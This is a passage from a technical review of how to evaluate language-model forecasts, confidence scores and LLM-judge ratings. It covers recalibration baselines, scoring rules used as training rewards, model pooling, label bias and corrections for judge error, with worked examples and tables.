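Scores in this study use the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. At an index of about 70, one point corresponds to a difference of about 0.006 in the Brier score.

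Murphy found no statistically clear gain from this correction for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, the gains were small, though they were larger when the model was not given the market price.

| Correction for Kimi K2.5 | Gain with the market price | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Platt scaling with source offsets | 0.98 | 1.80 |

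Even these gains may be overstated. Murphy fitted the correction for each forecast to all the other forecasts, but many questions appear with several deadlines, so those other forecasts could include the same question with a different deadline.

An offset is also limited because it can only raise or lower all the forecasts from a source. Murphy says that the model tends to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on those from DBnomics, an economic database. If this means its forecasts are too extreme on Polymarket questions and too cautious on DBnomics ones, each source needs its own slope.

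Source offsets change the scale of the forecasts and can also change which of two questions gets the higher probability, because they depend on where a question came from as well as on the forecast. A system with offsets may therefore gain some discrimination, but any competitor could easily use the same information about sources.

Murphy applied the correction to the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster but compared it with three rivals' forecasts as submitted to the ForecastBench leaderboard. Murphy's system scored 73.3, compared with 70.8 for Cassi, the only rival that had forecast all the questions. Correcting only one system probably mattered little here, because the correction barely helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate test with plain averaging and no correction, Murphy's system scored 73.2.

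That separate test compared versions with and without the structured summary, neither of them recalibrated. The summary raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, but did not raise it for GPT-5.4. Most of the gain was on prediction-market questions, where the standard deviation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs fell from nine percentage points to three.

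A change in boldness could explain some of this. But on market questions, the version without the summary scored 78.9, worse than the 81.5 it would have got by repeating the market price in its prompt. The summary may have stopped the model from moving away from a good price for poor reasons. Recalibrating both versions would help separate these explanations.

### Scoring rules as training rewards

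Developers can also train a language model to forecast by rewarding it for good scores. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five proper scoring rules as rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). For each rule, they trained the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events. The model produced eight forecasts per question, and the training made it more likely to repeat reasoning that had scored better than the average of the eight.

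All five scoring rules reward honest forecasts, but they penalise different errors most heavily, so models with limited training can end up forecasting differently depending on the rule used. The log score penalises confident mistakes especially heavily, while Beta(8,8) puts the most weight on errors near 50%.

The next table gives results on 965 new questions. Turtel and colleagues did not recalibrate the original model or the trained ones, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much recalibration would help. Shifting every forecast in a bin by that bin's average error lowers the Brier score by the average squared shift, which is at least the square of the expected calibration error (ECE). The last column subtracts the squared ECE from the Brier score.

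| Reward used in training | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Brier score minus squared ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 0.174 |
| Log score | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 0.163 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 0.162 |
| Spherical score | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 0.166 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 0.164 |

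Training with the Brier score as the reward improved the raw score by 0.021 and the score in the last column by 0.012, so a little over 40% of the raw gain could come from better calibration. This is only an estimate, because the actual miscalibration may be larger than the minimum and the correction uses the same outcomes as the test. The rise in AUC shows that training improved discrimination too.

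An analysis using the bias, information and noise model supports the same conclusion. For the model trained on the Brier score, less bias accounts for almost 60% of the estimated improvement, and more information accounts for most of the rest. For the model trained on the log score, more information accounts for only about 13% of the estimated improvement.

Multiplying the original model's log-odds would be a poor control here as well. Only 28.5% of the events happened, and training mainly moved forecasts toward lower probabilities. Platt scaling with a fitted shift could make that correction to the original model's forecasts with very little computation.

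Recalibration might also change the order of the trained models. The Beta(8,8) model has the worst raw Brier score of the five, 0.005 worse than the spherical-score model. Their AUCs are nearly the same, and Beta(8,8) is slightly ahead in the last column. Its worse Brier score could therefore be due entirely to its calibration.

Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for the log and Brier rewards. The average Brier scores were close (0.165 for the log reward and 0.166 for the Brier reward), and the average AUC was 0.7395 for both, so the higher AUC of the Brier-trained model in the table was probably luck. The log reward still gave better calibration, with an average ECE of 0.043 compared with 0.066 for the Brier reward.

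According to the bias, information and noise analysis, the Brier-trained models had more information but also more noise. If so, they should benefit more from averaging, which reduces noise. In the first set of runs, taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score by 0.0038 and the log-trained model's by 0.0026. It improved the original model's score by 0.0073, about a third of the improvement from training.

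### Pooling weaker models

Another way to improve on a single model is to combine its forecasts with those of other models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* tests whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. It uses ForecastBench forecasts from 70 language-model forecasters, arranged in 16 overlapping groups. In each group, it takes the model with the best Brier score as the benchmark and tests every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in total.

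| Pooling rule | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Groups with at least one such pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 6.2% | 8 of 16 |
| Linear pool with fitted weights | 28.1% | 11 of 16 |
| Log-odds pool | 4.6% | 8 of 16 |
| Log-odds pool with fitted weights | 7.5% | 8 of 16 |

The researchers conclude that learning the weights matters. But the fitted weights do not have to add up to 1, so they can change the scale of the forecasts as well as each model's share. For example, with weights of 0.4 and 0.4, a linear pool combines two forecasts of 50% into one of 40%. The pairs therefore received a correction based on past outcomes that the benchmark model in the main comparison did not.

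Fitted weights may have improved the linear pool much more than the log-odds pool partly because the models expected too many events to happen. A linear pool can correct this by lowering every forecast, but a log-odds pool without a shift can only move forecasts toward or away from 50%. Many ForecastBench questions combine two events, asking for example whether both will happen, and such questions often resolve "no".

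The calibration results fit this explanation. About 69% of the fitted linear pools had an ECE no higher than the benchmark's, compared with 26% of the fitted log-odds pools.

A fair baseline would give the benchmark model its own fitted weight or a full recalibration. Recalibrated single models did worse than the best pair in most groups, so some of the improvement probably comes from combining the models' information. But the 28.1% figure in the main comparison also includes the effect of the change of scale.

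The researchers also picked the best pair in each group after seeing the test scores. With about 70 pairs per group, that pair's lead may be partly luck, and someone choosing in advance might not pick it. The researchers chose the benchmark by its test score too, which makes it harder to beat.

Pairs did particularly well on financial questions, but the single models they were compared with were weak there. The best single models scored between 0.210 and 0.247 in the nine finance groups, compared with 0.075 to 0.111 in the politics groups. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. When forecasters have so little information about an outcome, much of their error comes from overconfidence, so a fitted pool could beat them largely by moving its forecasts closer to the base rate.

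## Confidence scores, answer probabilities and judge ratings in language-model evaluation

In most language-model benchmarks, the uncertain event is whether the model's own answer is right, rather than something in the future. A shared bias can affect a model's confidence in its answers, the probabilities that decide which option counts as its answer, and the share of its answers that an AI judge passes. Biased option probabilities or a biased judge can change the accuracy figure itself.

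### Three measures of confidence

Researchers commonly measure a language model's confidence in one of three ways:

- For stated confidence, they ask the model how likely its answer is to be right.
- For token probability, they read off the probability that the model assigned to its answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). Long answers have more tokens and so a lower total probability, which is why researchers often use the geometric mean per token.
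- For agreement among samples, they ask the same question several times and take the share of replies that give the most common answer. With ten samples, this share moves in steps of 10%.

Confidence scores, answer probabilities and judge ratings each have their own scale, which may not match the chance that an answer is correct. Stated confidence tends to be too high, so a method can look better calibrated just because it lowers stated confidence.

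Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and three methods rate its confidence in each answer. Each method splits the answers into a more confident half and a less confident half.

| | Original method | Every number lowered by 25 points | Better-informed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the upper half | 95% | 70% | 98% |
| Right answers in the upper half | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
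| Confidence in the lower half | 85% | 60% | 88% |
| Right answers in the lower half | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Brier score | 0.323 | 0.235 | 0.321 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.150 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Subtracting 25 points from every confidence score cuts the calibration error by five-sixths and gives the best raw Brier score, but it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The method with more informative scores has the worst calibration error of the three.

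### Calibration error before and after scaling

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports calibration error before and after temperature scaling. In tests of now-obsolete models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement among samples, often with half the error. The paper also tests asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, and using the most probable one. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

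| Method | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Brier score after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.223 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.234 | 0.084 | 0.214 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.132 | 0.050 | 0.201 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.209 |

Before temperature scaling, asking for four guesses instead of one lowered the error by 0.169. After scaling, the difference was 0.033, so fitting a single temperature could have produced about four-fifths of the improvement. Listing alternatives probably lowers a model's confidence in its top answer.

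On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, scaling reversed the ranking of two and four guesses by calibration error. Four guesses had the lower error before scaling (0.203 against 0.361), but afterwards two guesses had both the lower error (0.115 against 0.189) and the lower Brier score (0.252 against 0.284).

Even after scaling, the method with the lower calibration error can have the worse Brier score. For Claude 1 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, stated confidence had a lower scaled calibration error than agreement among samples (0.059 against 0.079) but a worse scaled Brier score (0.160 against 0.117). Some of the difference in Brier score may come from the answers, because the sampling method chose the most common of ten answers, which may be right more often than a single answer.

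### Recent comparisons with recalibrated baselines

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read a question and another model's response and estimate the chance that the response is correct. They compared its estimates with stated confidence on 1,953 responses, with and without recalibration.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.299 | 0.326 | 0.610 |
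| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.232 | 0.610 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.644 |
| Length of the response alone | 0.028 | 0.237 | 0.566 |
| Pinocchio | 0.107 | 0.164 | 0.863 |

Pinocchio's calibration error is far lower than that of raw stated confidence, but stated confidence has a still lower error after Platt scaling, and a predictor that uses only the length of the response has about a quarter of Pinocchio's error. The good evidence for Pinocchio is its AUC and its Brier score, which no rescaling of stated confidence came close to matching. (Isotonic regression raised the AUC of stated confidence slightly, probably by turning some wrongly ordered confidences into ties.)

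Some of Pinocchio's advantage comes from labels that identify the question's benchmark and the model that answered. Without these labels, its AUC was about 0.81. A fairer baseline would combine stated confidence with the same information, for example by adding a separate offset for each benchmark, but that seems unlikely to close so large a gap.

Pinocchio's ranking held up better on new models than its calibration did. On four models absent from its training data, its AUC was still about 0.8, but its calibration error rose to between 0.21 and 0.30. Platt scaling fitted to 100 labelled responses reduced the error to 0.07–0.08.

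Another recent result shows that recalibration can correct the scale of confidence scores with little effect on their ranking. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), a study of AI agents that deliberate together, isotonic regression cut the calibration error of confidence scores from 0.278 to 0.008, while the AUC changed only from 0.721 to 0.720. Scaling with a single temperature reduced the calibration error only to 0.142.

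*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case of temperature scaling on medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences of 50–100% into a range of roughly 50–62%. The ranking of answers by confidence stayed the same, so withholding the least confident ones gave the same error rates as before.

Temperature scaling corrects stated confidence poorly when accuracy is low, because it cannot bring a stated 90% below 50%, even if only 40% of such answers are right. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can make that correction. A baseline corrected only with temperature scaling may therefore remain overconfident and make a new method look better than it should.

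Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, gave every method the same corrections. They looked for patterns in a model's internal activity that distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones, and then tried to improve its confidence in three ways:

- Steering adds one of these patterns to the model's activity while it answers.
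- LoRA is a standard, inexpensive form of further training.
- DART is their own version of LoRA, which penalises changes to the model's activity other than those along the ambiguity patterns.

They applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration to the unmodified model and to each method. Their main measure combines calibration with how useful the confidence scores are for deciding whether to trust an answer. When they took confidence from token probabilities, steering's gain on this measure remained after recalibration in only one of seven models. The gains from LoRA and DART generally remained.

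The comparison between LoRA and DART is less clear. On AmbigQA, a set of often ambiguous trivia questions, DART gave the largest of the seven models a lower calibration error than LoRA did before any recalibration (0.090 against 0.127), but their scores on the usefulness measure were almost the same (0.778 and 0.777). DART with random patterns in place of the ambiguity patterns scored 0.774 on that measure, so the ambiguity patterns seem to have helped mainly with calibration on this dataset.

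### The prompt can change both scale and ranking

The token probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used this to compare two confidence measures on identical answers. Five open models answered questions from four datasets and stated their confidence. Kim and Kang then measured each answer's token probability twice, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer.

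| Confidence measure | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token probability looks better than stated confidence on calibration error after both the bare question and the original prompt. On AUC, it looks worse after the bare question but better after the original prompt.

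The two token probabilities have almost the same average calibration error, but they usually err in opposite directions. The probability after the bare question averaged 15% and was usually below the models' accuracy, while the probability after the original prompt averaged 73% and was always above it. Which one is better calibrated therefore depends largely on how hard the questions are. The higher probabilities were better calibrated in eight of the ten cases where accuracy was above 50%, and in none of the cases where it was below 50%.

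The rise in AUC shows that the original prompt also improved the ranking of the answers. Recalibrating the token probabilities separately for each prompt confirms this, giving a better Brier score with the original prompt (0.170) than with the bare question (0.196). But the same correction does not work for both prompts, since applying an isotonic map fitted for one to the other worsened the Brier score by 0.12 to 0.15.

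### Ranking measures and their limits

Some researchers compare confidence methods only by AUC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) does so because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025), in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, support this choice with a proof that, for a fixed classifier, a confidence measure reaches the highest possible AUC only if it ranks cases by their true chance of error.

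*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that AUC is less useful for deployment because a model can inflate all its confidences without changing its AUC. This matters to someone who will act on the confidences as given, but it matters less if a hundred labelled answers can correct the scale, as they did for Pinocchio. The choice of measure often changes which method ranks first. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, a 2026 benchmark of more than ten methods, found that the best at discrimination were often not the best at calibration.

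AUC also depends on correct marking of the answers, and the marking can share a bias with the confidence method. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem for answer length. Many automatic marking methods compare an answer's wording with a reference answer and mark long answers down, even if they are right. Total token probability, used as a confidence score, also falls as an answer gets longer, so it seems to detect errors when it is only detecting long answers.

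Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 30 of each are right. A method that gives every short answer the same confidence score, and every long answer the same lower score, has an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. If the marking wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, the method's AUC rises to 0.65. Recalibration would not reveal the problem, because the analyst would fit the correction to the same faulty marks.

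Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods with seven ways of marking answers, on four models and four datasets. Using an answer's length as its confidence score was competitive with proper confidence methods when answers were marked by word overlap or similar measures, but it came last when a language model marked them. Four people also marked each of 450 answers, and the language-model marks agreed with theirs most closely.

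Marking errors unrelated to the confidence method add noise and pull AUCs toward 0.5, but they do not systematically favour one method. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend marking with a language model, after checking its marks against human marks. They warn that the model's errors could still correlate with the confidence scores if the same model produces both the marks and the scores.

### A preference for one answer label

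On multiple-choice tests, researchers often read the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and count the most probable letter as its answer. Some models assign extra probability to one letter, or to one word such as "yes", whatever the question. This bias works like a constant added to that label's log-odds, so it can change which answer the model gives.

Suppose a model labels 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews. The table shows its log-odds for "positive" based on the review alone, and then with a constant 1.5 added to represent a bias toward that word.

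| Log-odds from the review | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Log-odds with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 30 | 0 | +4.5 |
| +1 | 15 | 5 | +2.5 |
| −1 | 5 | 15 | +0.5 |
| −3 | 0 | 30 | −1.5 |

The model labels 90% of the reviews correctly without the preference. Adding the preference changes the labels of the 20 reviews with log-odds of −1 to "positive", which lowers accuracy to 80%. Doubling the biased log-odds leaves accuracy at 80%, because no number changes sign. Subtracting 1.5 from the original biased log-odds restores accuracy to 90%.

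Suppose a researcher instructs the model to reason carefully, and the new prompt's only effect is to reduce the preference from 1.5 to 0.5. The AUC stays at 0.96, so the model is no better at telling the reviews apart, but accuracy rises by ten points, which could be mistaken for better reasoning. A fair comparison would correct for the preference under both prompts before comparing accuracy.

A preference for one answer can also raise a model's score. If 80 of the 100 reviews were positive, with the same proportions at each level, the biased model would score 92% and the unbiased one 90%. Multiple-choice benchmarks therefore need their correct answers spread evenly across the letters.

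*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed how large these effects could be in few-shot prompts, which give a model a few solved examples before the question. The models, including GPT-3, tended to predict labels that were common among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt and words that were common in their training data. The researchers measured this bias by replacing the question with meaningless text such as "N/A". In the film example, the model would give "positive" a probability of 82% (log-odds of 1.5) for such an input.

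*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) adjusted models' label probabilities so that a meaningless input would favour no label. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it vary less between prompts, without further training. A difference of that size between two uncorrected prompts could therefore come entirely from the model's preference for certain labels.

Later methods estimate the preference from real questions, since even "N/A" may suggest one label more than another. *Batch Calibration* (2023) uses the average label probabilities over a batch of questions, which can overcorrect if one label is the correct answer more often in the batch. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), which tested 20 models, reorders the options on a small number of questions to separate a preference for a letter from a preference for the answer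 beside it.

Label preference probably matters less for models that are nearly certain of their choice. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on scientific questions and found that almost all the probability went to a single answer token. An offset of 1.5 changes few answers when the margins are that large. Temperature scaling does not help these models because, according to the paper, the remaining differences between options are mostly noise.

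The preference still matters when margins are narrow, as they can be for small or partly trained models. It also matters when a language model judges another model's answer with a yes or no, because a judge that leans toward "yes" passes more answers, both right and wrong.

### How a judge's errors change the score

Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge because human marking is slow and expensive. A pass-or-fail judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. The answers it passes are therefore some of the right ones and some of the wrong ones:

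observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The observed rate is then 0.6 times the true rate plus 30 percentage points, so the judge overrates models whose true rate is below 75% and underrates those above it. The next table applies this judge to two models and then varies its error rates.

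| | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 90% | 70% | 66% |
| Model B, same error rates | 70% | 90% | 70% | 72% |
| Model B, if the judge is stricter with its answers | 70% | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Model A, if its answers are more persuasive | 60% | 95% | 55% | 75% |

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, Model B stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from ten points to six. A researcher would need more than two and a half times as many questions to detect the smaller gap. Equal error rates cannot reverse the ranking as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%.

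A judge whose error rates differ between models can make one look better than the other. If the judge is stricter with Model B, perhaps because its answers are terse, Model A appears to win by four points. In the last row of the table, Model A gets no more answers right but writes more persuasively, and its score rises by nine points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the right option. Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, 76.6% to 71.8%, but the judge passed 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. Gemma's 4.8-point lead therefore became a 12.7-point deficit.

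The main cause of the reversal was the judge's uneven sensitivity. In a labelled sample, the judge passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It was poor at catching wrong answers from either model, with a specificity of 40% for Qwen and 35% for Gemma. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced a similar reversal.

### Correcting judge scores with human labels

If people label a sample of answers, researchers can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solve the formula for the true rate:

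true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Model A's original 66%, this gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 60%. Epidemiologists have used the same correction for imperfect medical tests since the 1970s.

Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the test set and the labelled sample. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw judge score almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

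Another test of the correction used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' responses. Raw judgments gave biased win rates for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. With some judges, the raw judgments also put the models in the wrong order, and the correction helped recover the right one. However, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate closely matched models.

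Comparing models requires labels that can be used to estimate the judge's error rates on each model's answers. If evaluators save money by estimating the rates on one model's answers and using them for both, the correction only divides the observed gap by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For a judge better than chance, this divisor is between 0 and 1, so the correction enlarges the gap but cannot change which model scores higher.

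Fiedler tested this shortcut and two alternatives, with Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Estimate | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction using Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
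| Separate correction for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The shared correction made both errors worse, and its intervals still excluded the true lead. Separate corrections removed the false certainty, but they needed twice as many labels, and the interval for biology was more than 100 points wide. The judge's sensitivity and specificity for Gemma in biology added up to only 109%, so the formula divided by 0.09, which magnified sampling errors.

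PPI++ starts from each model's accuracy in its own labelled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the test set and on that sample. When the judge is poor, the best fraction is close to zero, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. The method worked well in math. In biology it identified the better model but overstated its lead, perhaps because Gemma happened to do especially well on the labelled questions.

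Lee and colleagues prefer the formula to PPI-type methods when the labelled sample contains easier or harder questions than the test set. In their simulations, when the true rate differs between the two sets but the judge's error rates do not, the formula stays unbiased and a simple version of PPI becomes biased. Fiedler's biology results show the effect of differing error rates. Both problems shrink if people label a random sample of each model's test answers.

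Estimating a model's accuracy directly from the labelled answers may be better than using those labels to correct a judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge score has lower variance than the direct estimate, assuming an unlimited supply of judged answers. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for lower variance, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark that compares models' responses.

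## How to test whether a gain survives recalibration

Scoring every method again after fitting the same kind of correction to each tests whether a gain survives recalibration. Most of the comparisons in the earlier sections lack this check, but a benchmark's author can usually add it without collecting new data, because it needs only the forecasts and the outcomes.

### The procedure

1. Score every method's probabilities as submitted.
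2. Split the questions into two halves. Keep all versions of a question, such as the same event with different deadlines, in the same half.
3. For each method separately, fit a recalibration map on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves. Use the same family of map for every method. Platt scaling, with its slope and shift, is a sensible default for yes-or-no questions.
4. Score the recalibrated probabilities.
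5. Compare the methods question by question, and estimate the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap that refits the maps each time.
6. Publish the scores from before and after recalibration side by side.

The swapping in step 3 is the test-time cross-validation that Ashukha and colleagues used for image classifiers. All methods must use the same family of recalibration map and the same data for fitting it. Their fitted slopes may still be very different, and should be if some methods are more underconfident than others.

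A paired bootstrap draws questions at random, with replacement, until it has a set as large as the original, then recalculates the gap between the two methods on that set. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps gives a 95% confidence interval. Each repetition scores both methods on the same questions, so a set that happens to be hard is hard for both. This matters because scores vary far more between questions than between methods. In Murphy's tests of 12 versions of a forecasting system, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and differences between versions for 2.7%.

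The recalibration maps are estimates too, so an interval that keeps them fixed leaves out part of the uncertainty. Murphy's intervals do this, as the paper acknowledges. If the analyst refits the maps but resamples the questions before splitting them, copies of one question can land in both halves, and the map is then tested on questions that helped to fit it. Resampling within each half avoids this.

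### A worked example

Suppose two methods estimate the probability of "yes" for 400 yes-or-no questions, half of which resolve "yes". The baseline's estimates are always 57% or 43%, and the new method's are always 73% or 27%. Each method is right as often when its estimate is above 50% as when it is below.

| | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Leans the right way, first half | 154 of 200 (77%) | 156 of 200 (78%) |
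| Leans the right way, second half | 146 of 200 (73%) | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Leans the right way, all questions | 75% | 80% |

Both methods are underconfident, the baseline much more so. Platt scaling fitted on the first half maps the baseline's 57% to 77% and the new method's 73% to 78%. Fitted on the second half, it maps the same two values to 73% and 82%. Each half is then scored using the map fitted on the other half.

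| Brier score | Baseline | New method | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 0.2199 | 0.1649 | 0.0550 | 0.036 to 0.074 |
| Recalibrated | 0.1887 | 0.1612 | 0.0275 | −0.004 to 0.059 |

Recalibration halves the gain, and the interval now includes zero. The interval also gets wider, because recalibration makes the forecasts more extreme, which increases the score differences on questions where the methods disagree. The intervals come from a normal approximation to the bootstrap and assume that both methods favor the correct answer on 240 questions, only the baseline on 60, only the new method on 80, and neither on 20. The new method's probabilities are clearly better as submitted, but 400 questions are too few to show that its forecasts contain more information. With the same percentages, 1,600 questions would be enough.

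Fitting and scoring on all 400 questions would have given 0.1875 and 0.1600. Both scores are too good by 0.0012, so the gap between the methods is unaffected here. The errors cancel because both recalibration maps have two parameters and are fitted to the same amount of data, and because the two halves happen to differ by the same amount for both methods.

### Extremizing the baseline to match

Some benchmarks have too few resolved questions to fit any recalibration map. The author can still multiply the baseline's log-odds by a constant chosen so that their average absolute value equals the new method's. In the example, a multiplier of 3.53 turns the baseline's 57% into 73% and improves its score to 0.1879, which shrinks the new method's lead from 0.055 to 0.023.

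This is a better control than a fixed multiplier such as √3, which may stretch the baseline far too much or too little. But it equalises boldness, and two methods with different amounts of information should not be equally bold. When both methods in the example report the same probability p, the gap between their scores is

(0.80 − 0.75) × (2p − 1)

At 73% confidence, this gives a gap of 0.023. If the new method's confidence were 95%, the matched baseline's would be too, and the gap would be 0.045. Both methods would then be overconfident, but the baseline would be penalized more because it is wrong more often. The size of the gap therefore depends on the new method's confidence.

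If the new method differs from the baseline mainly in assigning lower probabilities overall, the evaluator would have to match the average of the two methods' log-odds as well as the spread. Matching is most useful as a quick screen. If the matched baseline ties with the new method, there is little reason to think that the new method's predictions contain more information about the outcomes.

### Splitting the score with isotonic regression

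Murphy's 1973 split of the Brier score needs forecasts that fall into groups, but most systems give almost every question a different probability. Analysts usually sort the forecasts into bins, and the choice of bins can change the result. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew calibration charts for one set of rain forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three charts differed drastically.

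One proposal is to group the forecasts using isotonic regression, because no other order-preserving map scores better on the same questions under any proper scoring rule. As in Siegert's version of the split, miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Discrimination is the score for always forecasting the base rate, minus the recalibrated score.

Their example uses day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, on 86 days in the summer of 2016. The base-rate score was 0.244.

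| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score without miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.200 |
| Past rain frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.212 |
| ECMWF ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.214 |
| Statistical model without a weather model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.189 |

The ECMWF forecasts rank last as issued, below the base rate, but second once miscalibration is removed. The statistical correction improved their Brier score by 0.034 but reduced their discrimination, so the whole gain came from better calibration. The purely statistical model ranks first with or without miscalibration, but removing miscalibration reduces its lead over the ECMWF forecasts from 0.060 to 0.011.

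The isotonic map shows how the ECMWF forecasts were miscalibrated. It replaces every forecast between 40% and 81% with 48%, because it rained about equally often throughout that range.

This split fits and scores the map on the same questions, which is its weakness. Suppose a forecaster assigns random numbers to four questions, two of which resolve "yes". The numbers contain no information, so a fair recalibrated score would be 0.25. But isotonic regression uses the outcomes to fit the map, and in four of the six possible orderings this produces some apparent discrimination. The recalibrated score averages 0.16 over all six.

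The apparent improvement from overfitting shrinks as the number of questions grows, but it can differ between methods. Isotonic regression has less room to fit noise when a confidence score takes only a few values than when it takes hundreds. With a few hundred questions or fewer, it is safer to use the split to see where a gain came from and to measure its size with recalibration maps fitted on other questions. Dimitriadis and colleagues also provide uncertainty bands for their charts, but the bands assume independent cases, and forecasts for successive days or related events may not be independent.

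### What the area under the ROC curve can miss

The AUC can be computed without fitting a recalibration map. In the worked example, it is 0.75 for the baseline and 0.80 for the new method. If a method's raw score improves but its AUC does not, a change of scale is the first explanation to check.

However, two methods can have the same AUC even when one provides more useful information. Suppose the base rate is 50%. One method picks out a fifth of the questions as certain to resolve "yes", is always right about those, and cannot tell the rest apart. Its calibrated forecasts are 100% and 37.5%. Another method sorts the questions into two equal groups and forecasts 70% and 30%. Both have an AUC of 0.70, but the first has a better calibrated Brier score (0.1875 against 0.21) because the Brier score, unlike the AUC, rewards certainty. An improvement confined to the most confident forecasts can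 therefore look small on the AUC but matter a great deal to a user.

### Regressing outcomes on both methods

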